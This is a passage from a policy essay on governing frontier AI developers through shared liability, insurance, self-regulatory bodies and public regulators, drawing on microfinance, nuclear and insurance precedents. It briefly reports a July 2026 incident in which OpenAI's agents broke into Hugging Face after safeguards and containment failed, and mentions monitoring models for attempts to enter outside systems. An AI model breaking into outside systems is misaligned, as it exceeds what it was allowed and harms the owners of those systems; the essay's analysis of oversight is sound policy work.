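According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li Jia's (李佳) Chinese summary of that report, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided who could join, whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how it would divide testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some frontier models. The group did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

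Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

By Thomas's test, SAFA would be the kind of voluntary self-regulation he thinks competition will defeat. It would have the technical knowledge he wants in an SRO, but no statute would back it and no agency would oversee it. A member that found the standards too slow could presumably leave, and a rival that never joined could carry on as before. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA will become a barrier to smaller competitors and open-model developers who had no part in writing its standards. SAFA could both fail to restrain its members and shut out competitors if customers came to treat its approval as necessary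 while members found it easy to get.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report on SAFA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to get into outside systems, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

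President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and its text leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start".

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have a committee of independent directors meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor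 model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The Accord brings in Meta and Nvidia, which had resisted the federal plan, but requires less of them than Hassabis would have. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's directors. Regular meetings might lead signatories to compare results, but none of the four layers gives a company the right to see another's.

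None of these schemes pools money to compensate victims. Hassabis would have developers pay for testing, and Thomas would have them pay for the SRO. The administration's July plan left funding open, and SAFA's reported functions include no shared fund. Under the Accord, each company pays for its own controls. If a signatory caused a catastrophe in January 2027, the other five would owe the victims nothing under any of these arrangements.

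### How far private bodies can hold public power

A private body that can order a company off the market raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the executive the power to enforce them. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private organisation help with this work only if a government agency supervises it and keeps the final decision.

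The Supreme Court applied the idea in 1936, when it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. In 1940 it upheld a later coal law, under which producers' boards proposed prices and a government commission decided them. More recent cases have depended on how much control the agency actually has. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the private authority that writes safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could check whether the rules were consistent with the statute but could not change them for policy reasons. Congress soon gave the commission that power.

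FINRA's power to expel members is limited as well. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business while it waited for that review.

Thomas deals with the doctrine in a sentence, by giving his agency the final say over both rules and enforcement. The Alpine ruling suggests that the timing of the agency's review will matter too. A suspension of several months could take up most of a new model's commercial life, so a court might require the agency to review the order before it takes effect. Yet Thomas wants an SRO partly because it can act faster than the government. An agency that had to approve each suspension within days would need its own experts who understood the model, and Thomas relies on the industry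 partly because the government has too few of them.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, concedes in the abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (August 2026) that there is a serious argument for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority. The abstract is reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The argument is that the government has less expertise than the developers, its procedures are slow and sometimes arbitrary, and it is poorly suited to developing the science of testing models. Frazier calls this argument incomplete because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly, and its advocates may not fully acknowledge those failures or the constitutional barriers.

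Frazier also suggests that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government alone. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. An evaluator could avoid both problems only if neither Washington nor the developers controlled it, which would make it quite different from FINRA.

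The constitutional limit would largely not apply to SAFA as long as membership stayed voluntary, because the companies would not be exercising public power. It would apply to Hassabis's plan once participation became a condition of releasing a model in the United States. A government agency would then need the power to overrule the body, and the companies are currently planning SAFA without such an agency.

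## The case for monitoring by outsiders instead of rivals

Friedman and Thomas both want frontier developers to monitor one another, Friedman by making them share the cost of a disaster and Thomas by making them follow shared rules. Rival developers understand one another's technology, but they also have a common interest in rules that don't slow them down. Critics of peer monitoring would give the job to outsiders. Some favour insurers, who would have to pay the claims, and others favour a public regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law is largely sufficient, because it makes each company answer in court for the harm it causes.

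### Insurers with their own money at stake

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil criticises proposals for governments to license private verifiers, which would certify developers as safe. Each developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier, so lenient verifiers would win more business. An agency could take away their licences, but only if it knew enough to second-guess their technical judgments, in which case it would have little need for verifiers. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and leave the insurer to judge how safe they are.

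His model is car insurance. Nearly every US state requires car owners to insure against harm they cause to others, including pedestrians, who have no say in which cars other people buy. Because insurers may have to pay for those injuries, they have a reason to find out which cars are dangerous. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, among other things.

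Weil also draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the people it could hurt. An AI model, however, can harm people who neither developed nor use it, such as a company whose systems it breaks into, so customers have too little reason to demand thorough testing.

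Under Weil's scheme, an insurer would base a developer's premium on what it could observe before any loss: how much computing power the developer trains with, how its models do in safety tests, and how widely it deploys them. The insurer would charge extra where it couldn't tell how dangerous a model was, so a developer could lower its premium by letting the insurer see more. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, but the insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began training a new frontier model or released a model's weights so that anyone could run it. Insurers would have reason to price accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose customers if they charged too much. The government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct, so officials wouldn't need to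 judge AI models.

An ordinary insurer would be more independent than the mutual Trout proposes, because developers would not own it. Weil's example of car insurers partly answers Trout's worry that competing insurers would spend too little on safety research. Car insurers compete for customers but jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. An AI version would still require rivals to cooperate, but those rivals would be insurers, which have no AI models of their own to protect.

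Car insurers also see so many accidents that they can soon tell whether cars with good ratings lead to fewer claims. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Weil replies that insurers have never needed one. They covered satellite launches before they had any history of losses, and reactors before any had melted down. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover. But in 1957 they would sell only $60 million of reactor cover, and the government had to promise further cover.

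Insurers seem wary of AI too. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes the industry pulling back. Weil points out that some insurers already cover chatbot errors and AI-related cyber losses, but he accepts that these policies are smaller than the ones he has in mind. Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

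Thin cover also gives the insurer less reason to care about the worst risks. Suppose that in any year Birch has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 million of ordinary damage and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $100 billion blackout. The expected harm is $5 million a year from ordinary damage and $100 million a year from blackouts. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would expect to pay all $5 million for ordinary damage but only $2 million for blackouts. If Birch halved the chance of a blackout, the expected harm to the public would fall by $50 million a year, but the insurer would save only $1 million, which leaves little to pass on as a lower premium.

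Weil accepts that premiums will barely reflect extreme risks. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep public officials watching the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of AI agents, mostly prevent catastrophes too. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blames the break-in on weakened safeguards and failed containment. The argument is plausible for security failures but less convincing for biological weapons, where a safeguard might prevent one catastrophe but almost no everyday claims.

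Weil proposes shared residual liability for harm too large for private insurers to cover. He also suggests a public backstop like the federal terrorism insurance programme, which limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. Limited insurance capacity is therefore a reason to pool liability, even for someone who wants outsiders to do the inspecting. The lack of loss data supports only pools with retrospective premiums, which don't require an estimate of future losses because members pay for damage that has already happened. A mutual would have to set its premiums in advance with no better record of losses than other insurers, although its engineers might understand the technology better.

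### A public regulator in the lead

Insurers would accept risks based on what they could afford to cover, which may not match what the public would accept. Graham Steele argues that democratic oversight has to come first in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), an article for the progressive Roosevelt Institute. He draws on financial regulation to conclude that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow part in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also rejects reliance on the industry in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

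The history of FINRA's predecessor supports Steele. Under the system Congress set up in the 1930s, stock exchanges and the dealers' association did much of the supervising. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, experience exposed gaps in their supervision. In 1975 Congress let the SEC review more of their rules and disciplinary decisions. It also gave the agency greater power to change those rules, write its own and enforce the law directly.

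Thomas's model for AI has a strong supervisor because a weaker version had failings, and SAFA would start with no supervisor. Yet Nasdaq dealers were still overcharging customers in 1994, nearly two decades after the reform, and public regulators supervised many of the banks that failed in 2008. This history is better evidence that self-regulation needs a public supervisor than that one is enough. A public regulator has one clear legal advantage, which is that it would make the final decisions itself and so avoid the constitutional problem of private bodies holding public power.

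The main weakness of outside monitoring is a lack of people who understand frontier models. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) suggests a way to build that expertise. Developers would test their own models and, within six months of the proposed law's enactment, begin to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. Government testers could eventually supplement or replace these evaluators. Meanwhile, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. Developers might pay for the testing through a common fund, which would not cover victims' claims.

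A later bill that Anthropic drafted for congressional offices would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Assigning evaluators at random would address part of that objection.

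The government could deal with the shortage by paying experts more, licensing outside evaluators, or borrowing engineers from developers, as Thomas's SRO would. None of these requires developers to share one another's losses. The shortage is a reason for regulators to use private help, but it doesn't specifically support pooling.

### Each company's liability under existing law

Bessent helped develop the July plan for an AI regulator, but by September he was stressing the companies' own responsibility. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he said the government would not act as a liability shield for them and added, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown. By October, both men were arguing that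 existing liability law would be more effective than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

The law they rely on includes tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. Judges make most of it, and it covers risky activities by default, so it already applies to frontier developers, according to an article in Lawfare. Relying on it has advantages, because officials don't have to predict which dangers will matter and developers have no new rulebook to lobby over. Bessent's remark about a shield also points to a risk in government testing, since a developer whose model had passed could cite the result in court as proof that it had been careful.

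Whether existing law covers AI agents is less certain. Legal experts told Eastland that product liability and cybersecurity laws may not be strong enough. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and a customer who gave an agent its instructions. Congress or the states could settle these questions by statute, but a pool would not, because Friedman's rule takes effect only after a court has held a developer liable.

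Even if the law is clear, a developer such as Birch may be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages a court awarded. This is the best argument for pooling, because the other developers would then help pay the judgment. Compulsory insurance would also add money, up to the policy limit. But if the damage exceeded everything the industry could pay, or no payment could make up for it, the developers would be judgment-proof together. In those cases, Birch's inability to pay is an argument only for regulation that takes effect before the disaster.

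Supporters of liability can also support regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agrees in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026) that companies must pay for the damage they cause, but rejects this as an argument against regulating them. The administration is not relying on the courts alone either. On 9 October its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and threatened unspecified consequences for delay.

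### What Anthropic asked for in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside each company, limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and measures to slow development at the frontier. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out the mandatory tests. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. At the time, Anthropic was planning SAFA with Google and OpenAI.

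On liability, Amodei mainly wants Congress to leave existing law alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits, a position Anthropic had already taken in June. Amodei therefore agrees with Bessent and Sacks that existing liability law should stay, but not that it is enough. On testing he is closer to Steele. None of his five elements is an insurance requirement or a liability pool.

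Taken strictly, his rule on fault would exclude shared residual liability, under which Alder owes $44 billion for a blackout it did nothing to cause. The rule could also reduce what victims receive. Suppose a court assigned 60 percent of the blame for the blackout to Birch and 40 percent to the attacker, and made each liable only for its own share. Birch would owe $60 billion but pay only the $20 billion it has, and the attacker would presumably pay nothing, so the victims would recover a fifth of their losses. If Birch had taken reasonable care and the attacker had succeeded anyway, Birch would owe nothing, but it would still have to pay under the strict liability that Trout prefers.

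Anthropic has an obvious interest in a fault-based rule, under which it would owe nothing for a disaster at OpenAI or Google. On the day the essay appeared, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment with human intentions (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Under a fault-based rule, that caution could help Anthropic in court if one of its own models did harm. Shared liability would also give Anthropic a financial reason to press its rivals to take similar care, because it might have to pay for their disasters.

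## When firms that share liability monitor one another

A developer with a financial reason to press its rivals to be careful will do so only if it saves more than it costs and if no one else will do the job. Economists studied the same problem around 1990, after a bank in Bangladesh found that poor villagers who guaranteed one another's loans repaid them far more reliably than other borrowers did. Their models suggest that members of a pool will keep one another careful if they can easily see how much risk each member takes, can make a reckless member stop, and don't profit when another member fails. Frontier developers would have trouble meeting any of these conditions.

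### Villagers who guarantee one another's loans

The Grameen Bank lent about $70 at a time to people in groups of around five who had chosen one another. If one member failed to repay, the rest could not borrow again until the group had settled the debt. Borrowers defaulted on about 2 percent of these loans, compared with 60 to 70 percent at some other lenders. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, attributes much of the bank's success to peer monitoring. Neighbours can see what a farmer does with a loan, which a distant bank can't, and they have a reason to check if they have to pay for a default.

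Stiglitz's model has two neighbours who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. In an invented example, each borrows $100 and owes the bank $110. The safe project pays $200 nine times in ten, the risky one pays $250 six times in ten, and either pays nothing if it fails. The safe project is worth more on average, $180 against $150. But a borrower whose project fails repays nothing, so after repayment each neighbour can expect to keep $81 from the safe project and $84 from the risky one. Both therefore choose the risky project. In Stiglitz's model, the bank guards against this by keeping loans small.

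Now suppose each neighbour agrees to pay the bank $40 if the other defaults, provided their own project has succeeded.

| Choice | What each neighbour expects to keep |
|---|---|
| Both choose the safe project | $77.40 each |
| Both choose the risky project | $74.40 each |
| Only one chooses the risky project | $81.60 for the one who does, $66.60 for the other |

Neighbours who decide together will choose the safe project, and the bank can then charge less or lend more. But the guarantee doesn't make either of them want to be careful. If one chooses the safe project, the other still gains $4.20 by taking the risky one, more than the $3 it would have gained without the guarantee. The guarantee does give the careful neighbour a reason to prevent this, because it now loses $10.80 when the other takes the risky project.

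The scheme therefore depends on the careful neighbour noticing the gamble and being able to stop it, and Stiglitz assumes both. In his model, neighbours learn about each other with almost no effort because they live side by side. If one cheats, the other can force a reversal, for example under a contract that puts the loan in default and hands the project to the bank. A guarantee also exposes each neighbour to the other's bad luck. His proof that the gain from monitoring outweighs this extra risk covers only small guarantees, not those large enough to ruin the guarantor.

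Developers are much less able to monitor one another. Alder, one of the hypothetical developers, could test the models that Birch sells, but Birch would treat much else, such as its training runs and security, as a trade secret. Alder would also lack the neighbour's power to force a reversal.

Grameen's borrowers could also refuse to join a group with someone they thought unreliable. Stiglitz expects the safest borrowers to group together, then the next safest, until the riskiest have only one another. AI developers forming a voluntary pool might sort themselves in the same way and leave out the one that worries the others most. A compulsory pool would include that developer, but the members would have no say in whom they guaranteed.

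### Why each member leaves the checking to others

Stiglitz thinks peer monitoring would fail in large groups. Each member would prefer that somebody else did the work and took the blame for reporting a neighbour, and would lose too little from any one default to bother. Bengt Holmström proved a related result about teams in 1982, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) sets out the proof.

Several people produce something together. Each chooses how hard to work, but they can observe only the team's total output, *x*. A sharing rule pays member *i* an amount *sᵢ(x)*, and the payments add up to *x*. The team does best if each member works until the value of a little more effort equals the burden of that effort to the member, measured in dollars. Members will work that hard only if they keep the whole of each extra dollar they produce, so the slope of every member's *sᵢ* must equal 1. But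 the payments add up to *x*, so the slopes add up to 1 and can't all equal 1. No such sharing rule therefore gets the team to its best outcome. Border shows that this also holds for rules that jump suddenly at some level of output.

Teams can escape the problem if they are willing to give up some of their money. One rule pays every member a bonus if output reaches the best possible level and nothing otherwise, with the bonuses set so that some money is always left over. Everyone then loses a lot if one person slacks. A liability pool could do the equivalent by charging members more than the victims' damages and giving the excess to someone outside the pool. The private governance proposal that Thomas discusses works a little like this, because every member could lose its legal protection over one member's failure, regardless of how much damage it caused. Such rules can backfire, because a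 member who expects someone else to fail has no reason to make an effort.

Friedman's exhaustion threshold partly addresses this problem because it stops a firm from passing its first losses on to its rivals. But monitoring other firms is still a collective effort whose benefits all members share.

Suppose six developers share liability and one of them causes a disaster. After it pays what it can, the other five owe the remaining $50 billion, or $10 billion each. If inspecting that developer would have cut the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points a year, the inspection would have saved each of the other five an expected $10 million a year, and all five together $50 million.

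If the inspection costs $20 million a year, no firm will buy it alone, because it would save that firm only $10 million. If the five firms shared an inspector, each would pay $4 million. If the inspector examined all six developers at $4 million per firm for each inspection, each developer would pay $20 million a year for inspections of the other five and save $50 million.

The six might still fail to hire one. Three firms could split the cost of inspecting a fourth, at about $6.7 million each, and come out ahead. The remaining two would save $10 million each and pay nothing. Every firm would like to be one of those two, so each has a reason to delay, claim it can't afford its share, or question whether the inspection is necessary. Compulsory fees would solve this. So would a mutual that charges for inspections through its premiums, if developers had to buy its cover.

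Unequal shares make free-riding less likely. When Birch's blackout left $80 billion unpaid under Friedman's rule, Alder owed $44 billion, Cedar $24 billion and Damson $12 billion. The same inspection would have saved them $44 million, $24 million and $12 million a year, respectively. Alder or Cedar would have bought it alone for $20 million, although each would have preferred the other to buy it. A pool with a few very large members can therefore produce some monitoring without a common inspector, as long as those members can pay what they owe.

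The sums are much smaller for reactor owners. At the maximum retrospective premium of about $158 million, cutting the probability of an accident by one in a thousand saves an owner $158,000 a year per reactor. The owners of the 94 other reactors would together save about $15 million, so a $20 million inspection wouldn't be worthwhile even if they all shared the cost.

A cut of that size is implausibly large for a reactor. The 1970s government estimate that Trout cites is one serious incident per 20,000 years of operation, or a yearly probability of 0.005 percent. Eliminating that risk would save another owner at most $7,900 a year per reactor. Even on the insurers' more pessimistic estimate of one in 400 years, it would save at most $395,000. Reactor owners do inspect one another, so they must have stronger reasons than avoiding the premiums.

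### When a competitor's failure is good for business

These calculations include only the liability payments that a rival's disaster would impose on the other firms. But a developer that loses its reputation also loses customers and engineers, and some of them will go to its competitors. The more the other five firms would gain this way, the less an inspection is worth to them.

| What each of the five gains from the failure | Net loss to each | Yearly value of the inspection to each | Yearly value to all five |
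|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $10 million | $50 million |
| $4 billion | $6 billion | $6 million | $30 million |
| $6 billion | $4 billion | $4 million | $20 million |
| $12 billion | −$2 billion | −$2 million | −$10 million |

If each of the five firms gained $6 billion from the disaster, the common inspector would only just pay for itself. With gains above $10 billion each, the firms would be better off financially if the disaster happened. In practice, the gains would be uneven. The firm with the most similar product would probably win the most customers, and its engineers would also be among the best qualified to judge the failed firm's model.

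A disaster could instead hurt every developer. If public anger or new restrictions cost each of the five another $5 billion, the same inspection would be worth $15 million to each and $75 million in total. This is the informal liability that Trout and colleagues describe. Which effect is larger probably depends on the disaster. Customers might blame a break-in on one company's poor security and move to a rival, but a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could discredit the whole industry.

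Competition also makes the monitors harder to trust. A farmer gains little if a neighbour loses a loan, but Alder gains time whenever somebody delays Birch's next model, whether or not the model is dangerous. Rivals that can stop one another might therefore be too strict as well as too lenient, and Birch could dismiss a real warning as a commercial tactic. An inspector shared by the firms but staffed by outsiders would be more credible, though it would need a way to learn what the firms' engineers know.

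### When covering one another does harm

People who share risks can also undo incentives set by others. An insurer often makes customers bear part of a loss so that they stay careful. If friends agree to cover that part for each other, they all have less reason to be careful. Claims rise, and the insurer has to charge more or cover less. Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz showed that such informal insurance can leave everyone worse off, including the friends.

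Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, explains when an insurer is helped or harmed by customers who also insure each other. If the customers know only what the insurer knows, their arrangement harms the insurer, which could have offered the same cover itself and had reasons not to. If they know more, for example whether a loss came from bad luck or carelessness, they can insure each other against bad luck alone. The insurer is then better off, because its customers face less risk and will accept less generous terms.

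Suppose an insurer makes Birch bear the first $5 billion of any loss, and Alder and Cedar privately promise to reimburse Birch. The promise is harmless only if they can distinguish attacks nobody could have stopped from attacks Birch should have prevented, and pay only for the first kind. Friedman's exceptions to the exhaustion threshold raise the same problem because they let rivals start paying before Birch has spent everything.

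Varian also compares a monitor that can make the careful choice a dollar cheaper for the people it monitors with one that can make the careless choice a dollar more expensive. Whoever employs the monitor should prefer help to punishment. Although both make carelessness relatively less attractive, help also makes people more willing to take part. This supports Friedman's hope that developers who share liability would share safety tools, which lower the cost of care for every member.

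Peers can also be bribed to overlook a bad risk. In another of Varian's models, a bank interviews one randomly chosen member of a group and then lends to everybody or nobody. Suppose four good borrowers would each earn $50 from a $100 loan, and a fifth person, who would lose the whole loan, offers them $25 each to be let in. The bank has a one-in-five chance of interviewing the fifth person and refusing them all. Otherwise each good borrower makes $75, so on average they make $60, more than the $50 they would earn without the fifth person. They would turn the fifth person away only if their own projects earned more than $100 each.

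The bank can make the bribe fail by lending in sequence, as Grameen did, so that a default by an earlier borrower cuts off later ones. If the fifth person has an even chance of borrowing before any given member, that member expects to make only $40 by accepting the bribe. Developers are unlikely to pay each other cash for leniency, but they could offer a licensing deal or a lenient vote. Leniency would be harder to obtain this way if a member's failure quickly deprived the others of something they valued.

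### Lending experiments in the Philippines and Mongolia

The Grameen Bank combined guarantees with regular meetings and further loans for people who repaid, so repayment there doesn't prove that the guarantees worked. Giné and Karlan (2009), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, tested the guarantee by removing it at the Green Bank of Caraga, which lent to women with small businesses on the Philippine island of Leyte. Borrowers met weekly in lending centres, in groups of five whose members guaranteed one another's loans. Starting in August 2004, the bank ended the guarantee at 80 of 169 centres, chosen at random. It also moved shared savings into individual accounts, but kept the weekly meetings at which everyone could see who paid.

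The published version, *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014), follows the centres for 34 months. Among existing borrowers, about 3 percent of loans still had money overdue 30 days after the final payment date. Ending the guarantee raised that figure by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so the result is consistent with no effect or with an increase of up to about three points. The share of money overdue was tiny and didn't change. Converted centres had nearly three more active borrowers than they would otherwise have had, against an average of 15.

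In a survey about a year into the trial, Giné and Karlan found that members of converted centres also knew less about which of the others had missed payments. The guarantee had therefore made members monitor one another, as Stiglitz predicted, but the extra monitoring seems to have added little to repayment. The public meetings and the wish for another loan may have been enough to keep borrowers repaying. However, borrowers with weaker social ties to the rest of their centre did default more after the change.

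Those borrowers had all joined under the guarantee, which may have kept out risky borrowers. A second trial therefore randomly assigned 124 villages to loans with a group guarantee, loans without one, or loans whose guarantee ended after the first cycle. The bank opened centres in 68 of them, and repayment did not differ significantly among the three types. But in a comparison of 44 centres, bank staff spent about 90 minutes more per week collecting repayments at each centre that had never had a guarantee. The bank may therefore have done some of the work that peers would otherwise have done. Weil and Steele want the same substitution for AI, with an insurer or a regulator in the bank's place.

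*Group lending or individual lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 1,148 poor women in 40 Mongolian villages. XacBank offered group loans in some villages, individual loans in others and none in the rest. It did not require weekly repayment meetings. Repayment did not differ significantly between the two kinds of loan. But after 18 months, women in the group-loan villages were 10 percent more likely to own a business than women in villages with no loans, and their households ate better. They also gave less money to relatives and friends. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that the joint guarantee discouraged women from spending the loans on things other than investment.

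Individual loans had no significant effect on business ownership or consumption overall. *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) reports that group loans did not raise household income either. Individual borrowers also had to offer collateral, so the comparison isolates the effect of liability less well than the one in the Philippines. A study of an Indian lender that switched from individual to group liability found fewer missed payments, but the lender changed its interest rate and instalments at the same time.

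Laboratory-style experiments come closer to the choice an AI developer faces, because they measure how much risk people take as well as whether they repay. In one, in a Peruvian market, joint liability made people take more risk when they knew what their partners were doing, but letting them choose their partners strongly reduced risk-taking. Another found that people took more risk when they had limited information, because their partners would bail them out. This effect weakened when partners had to approve one another's projects in advance. Under Friedman's rule, developers would share losses without any right of approval. A safety body that had to approve each release would give them that right, and an SRO like the one Thomas proposes would come close.

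Joint liability can even cause defaults. Borrowers who could repay their own loans may decide not to if they can't also cover the rest of the group, since the lender will cut them off either way. Giné and Karlan describe what happened after a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that led Muslim borrowers to stop repaying. In 80 percent of credit groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, but this was true of only 20 percent of neighbourhoods. Joint liability seems to have pushed some groups into defaulting together. Developers who owe a share of the damages from a very large disaster could similarly choose bankruptcy over payment.

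All these borrowers dealt with each other constantly and made repayments every few weeks or months, so they soon noticed when one was careless. Developers in an AI pool would not get that kind of feedback. A developer could cut corners for years before anything went wrong, and its rivals would not know whether their monitoring had worked.

### Bank owners and insurers

From the 1860s until the 1930s, shareholders in US national banks had double liability. If their bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. This gave the people who elected the bank's directors more to lose if it failed, but it did not make them pay when a competing bank failed. Evidence that double liability made banks safer would therefore support raising each developer's own liability, but it would not show that developers who share liability would monitor one another.

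State guaranty funds do make competitors pay, and Friedman took them as his model. Mayers, Lee and Smith, in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, compared property and liability insurers before and after states passed guaranty laws, mostly between 1969 and 1982. Insurers' investments became riskier after the laws took effect. States acted at different times, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the change. The increase was significant for insurers owned by shareholders but not for mutuals. That is mildly encouraging for Trout's proposal, though a mutual with thousands of policyholders is very different from one that a few developers control.

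Guaranty funds have the kind of exhaustion threshold that Friedman proposes, but insurers still took more risk. Bohn and Hall (1997), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, offer an explanation. Once a fund guarantees claims, customers have less reason to care whether their insurer is sound, much as insured depositors have less reason to watch their bank. A weak insurer can then raise money quickly by selling more policies.

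More than a third of the failed insurers in the study had increased their premium income by over 50 percent in the two years before failure. Growth was fastest in lines of business where claims arrive years after the premiums. Rapid growth might itself have caused some of the failures, but its concentration in these lines fits the idea that struggling insurers were borrowing from their customers.

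This danger is smaller for AI, because most potential victims of a disaster never chose the developer and have no business to take elsewhere. Large business customers and lenders do choose, and they might worry less about a reckless developer if its rivals guaranteed its debts to them. A pool that paid only for harm to third parties would largely avoid this problem.

The insurers' record is also discouraging for peer monitoring, since companies that had to pay for failed competitors evidently didn't prevent the extra risk-taking. Each paid only a small part of any one failure, as reactor owners would. Bohn and Hall found less of this risk-taking where state regulators had more resources, so public supervision seems to have prevented some of what shared liability did not.

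## What led reactor operators to inspect one another

US reactor owners had shared liability for four years before they founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that sharing liability led them to inspect one another. In his account, the accident made owners realise that Price-Anderson had turned them into one another's insurers. He calls the Act a "suicide pact" and INPO the industry's immediate response to it. If he is right, INPO is strong evidence that a liability pool can make its members watch one another. But INPO's founders gave other reasons, and the pool could have cost them very little.

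### From the accident to the institute

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident of 28 March 1979, and it published its report in October. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, Kemeny's first recommendation was that the regulator should prescribe strict standards but the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The operators formed INPO two months after the report, and INPO's web page *our history* describes the institute as a response to the Kemeny Commission.

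The operators had the idea before Kemeny reported. William Lee, the president of Duke Power and chairman of INPO, told the NRC's commissioners on 11 March 1980 that many people in the industry had seen the need for such a body in April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). He said they had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was wrong. Lee said the companies now understood how much they depended on one another for safety and for nuclear power's future, but he did not mention the liability pool.

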